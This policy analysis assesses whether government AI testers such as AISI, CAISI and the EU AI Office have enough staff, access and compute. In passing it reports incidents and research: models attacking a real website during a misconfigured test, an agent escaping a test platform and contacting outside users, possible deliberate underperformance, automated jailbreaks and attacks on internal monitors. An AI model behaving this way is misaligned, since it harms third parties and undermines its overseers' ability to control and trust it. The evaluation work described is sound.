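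The table compares these arrangements with what governments have.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and staff, much as for the company's own risk assessors | Anthropic can remove agreed categories of information but cannot block a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved employees for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm most of what employees say |
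| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and internal-only models are off limits |
| AISI | Models that companies agree to share, often before release | Depends on its agreements with developers |
| AI Office | General-purpose models on the EU market, by law, including source code | The AI Act protects trade secrets |

METR probably knows more about Anthropic's development of its models than any government body does. But a company cannot redact what it must hand over to the Commission, although the Commission may have to keep it secret. The Commission's AI Office could therefore ask for much of what METR saw, if its staff knew the evidence existed.

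Embedded evaluators also cover only part of what governments test. OpenAI's first assessments focus on whether models work against their developers during training and internal use. Testing whether a model could help a state build a weapon may require secret intelligence, which neither METR nor Apollo can normally use.

Outside evaluators compete with governments for staff. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand frontier models and hold no shares in the company, a rare combination that governments also look for. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI together have 12 people, while the AI Safety unit may have only about 20 technical staff. Demand will probably rise, because companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. If five developers each took two teams of six, they would need 60 people.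 Some of these people would otherwise work for AISI, but others would never have accepted a government job.

Governments can still benefit from outside evaluators' results without employing them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on the models' raw reasoning, so officials can use it to compare rival companies. But the companies have power over the terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication. That delay is sensible for a security flaw but less so for a finding that a minister needs before a release. A public body that relies on these reports needs to know which questions the evaluators were not allowed to investigate.

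### Sharing work between governments

The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. They tested its capabilities in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests, so the exercise probably saved little labour. Its main value was that the institutes could compare results. If one team got a model to solve 20% of a set of tasks and the other got it to solve 40%, the first would learn that its elicitation was weak, which would be hard to discover alone.

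Two governments could save more by dividing the testing between them, with one covering biology and the other cyber. Each would then depend on results it could not check well and on its political relationship with the other. Britain lost access to American companies' new models for 17 days in September 2026, so a government that had given up its own cyber team would have been badly placed.

Shared software carries less risk. AISI open-sourced Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, in May 2024. An Inspect task has a dataset of questions or challenges, a solver that gets the model to attempt them, and a scorer that marks the results. Because the parts are separate, an institute in Tokyo can take a task written in London, replace the solver with its own scaffold, and see whether the model does better. This can save a new institute months of infrastructure work. The contractor on the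 Commission's sixth lot could also build on Inspect, which already does part of what that lot requires.

Inspect runs whatever tasks its users give it, so a badly designed task will still produce a wrong score. Institutes cannot publish their best tasks, because developers might train on them. Each institute therefore has to build its own tasks or exchange them privately with governments it trusts.

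### What AI agents can do

No government body publishes the share of its evaluation work that AI agents do, and the share varies widely between steps. Software has long run the tests, and AI systems now do much of the grading and coding. In the 2024 joint test, the American evaluators used a language model to grade some answers about safeguards. CAISI's listed projects include automated attacks on AI agents and checks on whether benchmarks are statistically valid. METR used most of its free tokens at Anthropic to analyse data.

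Evidence from inside a developer suggests that AI can already contribute more than this to research. Bot Mutiny reported that METR guessed AI was responsible for most, perhaps about 80%, of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, though METR called this judgment substantially uncertain. This overall figure does not measure how well agents choose which experiment to run next, a skill that elicitation depends on.

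Much of elicitation is trial and error to raise a score, which suits agents, so they will probably take over a good part of it, perhaps soon. Judging whether an evaluation is valid is harder to automate because there is no score to improve. An agent can offer an opinion on whether a cyber range resembles a real network, but people who know the threat have to decide whether to trust that opinion.

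The best AI agent for automated testing of a model may come from the same developer, or even be the same model. An agent with the same blind spots will overlook the same failures, and if models ever underperform deliberately, a closely related agent might not report it. A government can use a rival company's model as a check, but it needs access to both models.

If people must do a share *h* of the work and AI agents make the rest *a* times faster, a team's output rises by a factor of 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*a*). With *a* at 5, a team of eight does the work of about 22 people if *h* is 20%, and about 15 if *h* is 40%. If *h* is 20%, even infinitely fast agents could not raise output more than fivefold. These shares are guesses, but reducing the human share matters more as agents get faster.

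Developers are speeding up too. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, tasks become too easy in about half the time, so evaluators have to replace them about twice as often. A small public team would then fall behind without automation and might barely keep up even with it.

### Judging tests that somebody else ran

These substitutes can replace staff only as far as a public body can judge evaluations it could not perform itself. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS pushed their noses down. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign regulators, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess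 independently how Boeing proposed to certify it.

Boeing's employees worked for the company whose aircraft they were checking, so the case is closer to a developer's own tests than to hiring METR. But independent evaluators make mistakes too. In a cyber test by the security firm Irregular, a misconfiguration let OpenAI's models reach the internet, and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. OpenAI disclosed that one model attacked the real website. An experienced buyer might have asked before the test whether the network was cut off from the internet and whether anyone had checked the target's name.

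Checking a contractor's evaluation takes less work than doing one. If a contractor misgrades 5% of its transcripts, an official who reads 59 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. At half an hour each, the reading takes about four days. The government could also give two contractors the same model without telling them it has done so, or include a model whose abilities it already knows.

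These checks are worse at exposing weak elicitation. A transcript does not show what the contractor never tried, and two weak contractors may get the same low score. To test for this, the buyer needs a research engineer to spend a week or two trying to beat the contractor's result on a few tasks. The official also has to know what the evaluation was meant to establish. OpenAI recommends that a report on an outside evaluation describe the software around the model and state the claim the evaluation was designed to test.

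A body that buys its testing in all five of the EU's risk areas might therefore manage with roughly 13 technical people: a specialist and a research engineer for each area, plus one evaluation scientist, one security engineer and one programme manager. This rough estimate is a little under half of the 28 people needed to do the minimum in-house. The AI Safety unit may already have that many technical staff, but some of them also examine documents and prepare cases.

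Staff who only review other people's evaluations lose their skill, because elicitation techniques change within months. A body that contracts out most of its testing should keep doing complete evaluations in at least one risk area. This would also help recruitment, since few good research engineers would accept government pay to check other people's transcripts all day.

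## What government evaluators have delivered with the staff they have

Government evaluators do not publish most of what they find, so their public output understates what they can do. The UK's AISI tested more than 30 models between its launch in November 2023 and December 2025, a little over one a month, and shared the results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI had a public record of more than forty evaluations by June 2026, according to *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) by The Standing, an unofficial tracker. But NIST's list of publications shows only a handful of model evaluations, so most of the forty were probably never public. The EU AI Office does not appear to have published any evaluations.

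The table gives the main public evaluations of named models in 2026, drawn from the publication lists of AISI and NIST. Neither list includes team sizes or test durations.

| Published | Tester | Models | What they tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | First model to finish a 32-step attack |
| Spring | AISI | GPT-5.5 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | Second model to finish a multi-step attack |
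| July | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | Open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability, cyber, safeguards | Probably the best open model at its release |
| July | AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Cyber | Behind the leading closed American models |
| September | AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Behaviour in simulations | More unsanctioned attacks than earlier OpenAI models |
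| December | AISI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | A new cyber range, Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra solved it |

AISI also tested seven models on two cyber ranges in March. In November 2025 it reported alignment tests of three Claude models, including an unreleased version of Opus 4.5. The table leaves out AISI's research on safeguards, persuasion and biological models, which takes up much of its staff's time.

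### AISI's main findings

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long defenders have before a dangerous ability spreads beyond the companies that can control it. Testers gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from 18 that a data analyst might solve to eight that usually require ten years' experience in security. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

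The same models then attacked The Last Ones, the simulated company network, ten times each with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. The headline gap of 4 to 7 months comes from these two results. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

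The headline estimate is for the best open model. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best at hacking even when new. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It trusted the range results less than the task results because it has few ranges, and it warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The estimate is still useful for planning, because a hospital group that needs a year to replace its old servers has to start before criminals can download a capable model.

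Mythos Preview finished the whole 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This shows that the model can complete the attack, but ten runs are too few to measure how often it succeeds. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

By December AISI needed a harder range. Its earlier ranges contained vulnerabilities that the designers had arranged into an attack route. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a company network that AISI designed with security in mind and without a planted route, so the model had to find its own. Both Astra models succeeded with their cyber safeguards switched off. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Zero Energy was the hardest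 range AISI had built. When models beat a range on first use, evaluators can no longer use it to measure how much better the next model is, so the specialists who built it have to start on another.

Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a government test found anything the developer did not already know, because AISI's summaries rarely compare its results with the developer's. The July incident is an exception, since it happened on AISI's own platform and neither developer could have reported it first. AISI and GitHub, the software-sharing site the agent had used, then removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had contacted, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

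AISI's work on safeguards also adds to what companies publish. In February 2026 it released an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's protections across many requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems. In July AISI described attacks on the monitors that frontier companies use internally to catch misbehaving AI. Companies had to give AISI's staff access to these systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) confirms that US and UK government testers had access to its systems at various stages of development.

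AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, used two years of tests to show how fast models were improving. They succeeded more than 40% of the time on software tasks that take a person an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023. In cybersecurity, they advanced from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to some expert-level tasks in 2025. In chemistry and biology, they outperformed people with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work. Measuring such a trend requires access to several companies' models, which is one of the better arguments for a public tester. The figures were soon out of date, as Zero Energy shows.

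### Advice to the prime minister

AISI's directors also use its findings to advise ministers. On 30 November 2026 the institute published Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of models improving themselves without people had come much closer in recent months. They were highly uncertain, but believed that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

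Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee that day and called for an international agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI. The letter's influence on these decisions is hard to judge because he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. But few governments have advisers who test unreleased models themselves. The directors' advice on self-improvement probably had a weaker basis than their advice on hacking, since it concerns work inside companies, which AISI can see only as far as the companies allow.

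The letter also gave the institute more work. AISI has to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government did not announce AISI's share. If it is small, the same staff will have to write the proposals, help foreign institutes and build harder tests.

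### The AI Office since August 2026

So far the AI Office has mainly asked companies for information. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reported that the Office sent its first formal requests in late August to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models. The news site Forkast gave the same number and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients. It said the questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency, and that the Office had issued no fines in its first 32 days of enforcement.

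The requests followed a year of less formal contact. The European Commission says that from August 2025 the Office received information from the providers of the most advanced models and held technical meetings with them about how they assess risk. Much of that work is confidential, so the Office may know more than it has made public. The Commission also expects its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, to support model testing, so it intends to do some testing.

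The Office's AI Safety unit had 38 people in July 2026, or at most 1.3 per provider. Including the regulation and compliance unit raises that to at most 2.4. If only 20 of the safety unit's staff are technical, it has at most two technical staff for every three providers.

This is probably enough staff to read the providers' replies. If a technical specialist and a lawyer spent two weeks on each reply, thirty replies would take one pair 60 weeks, or 20 pairs three weeks. But 20 technical staff could test models in only three of the EU's five risk areas at the minimum level.

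One criticism of the Office is that it learned from a company's blog about the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026. This is partly defensible because the Office's enforcement powers began only on 2 August. More staff would not have removed the exemption for testing before release, but they might have built regular contact with the company's engineers and heard about the escape sooner. The European Commission said the Office has since opened a secure tool for company staff to report possible violations.

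### CAISI's record and the reported order to stop publishing

CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published it on 17 July. It rated the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and its cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6. AISI reached the same conclusion about cyber ability on its narrow tasks, which makes both results more credible. CAISI also reported two weaknesses that a developer has little reason to advertise. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models CAISI used for comparison.

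The assessment appeared after the Trump administration had reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented June's executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported the directive on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, then asked two White House officials to let publication resume, in a letter his office announced on 30 June in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

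CAISI has published at least three assessments since then, of Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the last of which was released in August. All three models are Chinese, as were the DeepSeek models it evaluated in 2025 and April 2026. Either the pause was short or it covered only American models. CAISI has agreements to test the models of five American companies, but its findings are not public. The government has also declined to publish its framework for reviewing models, and in September organisations on the left and right asked for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

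The centre's other output is mostly guidance on how to test. It has published papers on the statistics of evaluations and on monitoring AI after release. A draft on uplift studies is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Guidance suits a small staff inside a standards agency because other testers can use it without CAISI's help.

### What more staff would not fix

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. AISI could not simply test the model after release, because Anthropic offered it only to approved partners.

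Late that month, reports emerged that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic either. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The White House's request to hold models back explains the second refusal better than the first. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that when access returned in October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent. Bloomberg described AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, but its funding and 100 technical staff had not prevented the loss of access.

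People disagreed about what the Mythos 5.1 episode meant. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years was "unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wanted compulsory testing. But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier, which suggests that each company still decided whether to give access, a decision that a British law could have helped with.

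Time is another limit. If companies submit models 30 days before release and an assessment takes 22 days, as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did, the developer has eight days to fix whatever the testers find. More staff could shorten assessments by testing cyber and biology at the same time, but they could do little to shorten an uplift study in which volunteers need four weeks to learn a laboratory task with the model's help. Governments can make time for such studies only by starting earlier in a model's development, which again requires the company's agreement or a law.

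Computing is cheap for ordinary tests. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the Opus 4.6 price, giving a model five attempts at each of AISI's 96 narrow cyber tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would cost at most about $20,000, which is less than two months' salary for a researcher in the middle of AISI's pay scale.

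Longer tasks cost more to run. Twenty tasks of 5 billion tokens each, with five attempts at each, would cost $425,000 per model. Testing ten models a year would then take about 5% of AISI's £66 million budget, but over 40% of CAISI's budget of about $10 million. The newest models may also cost more per token. If CAISI hired five more engineers without buying more computing power, they might spend their time deciding which runs to cancel because it couldn't fund them all.

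### Staff or access

Access to models limits AISI more than staffing does. It could not have tested Mythos 5.1 in September even with twice as many technical staff, and it could probably have tested GPT-6 Astra with half as many, though less thoroughly. Good staff help AISI get access, and it needs them to replace tests that have become too easy for newer models. But a year of good recruitment would achieve little if American companies stopped sharing models before release.

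At the AI Office, the shortage of staff matters more than gaps in legal access. The law lets the Office demand documents and evaluate models on the EU market. It has demanded documents from over 30 providers, but there is no public sign that it has evaluated a model under this power. Contractors can build tests for the Office, but it needs its own specialists to turn the results into a case. Better legal access would help mainly with testing before release and with incidents inside companies.

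CAISI has better access than AISI, backed by the threat of export controls, so staff and money limit its testing more than access does. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, judged that AISI had more overall capacity, according to The Next Web. Hiring more evaluators would let CAISI test more models and risk areas for the government, but Congress, other countries and the public would benefit much less unless CAISI could also publish its findings on American models.
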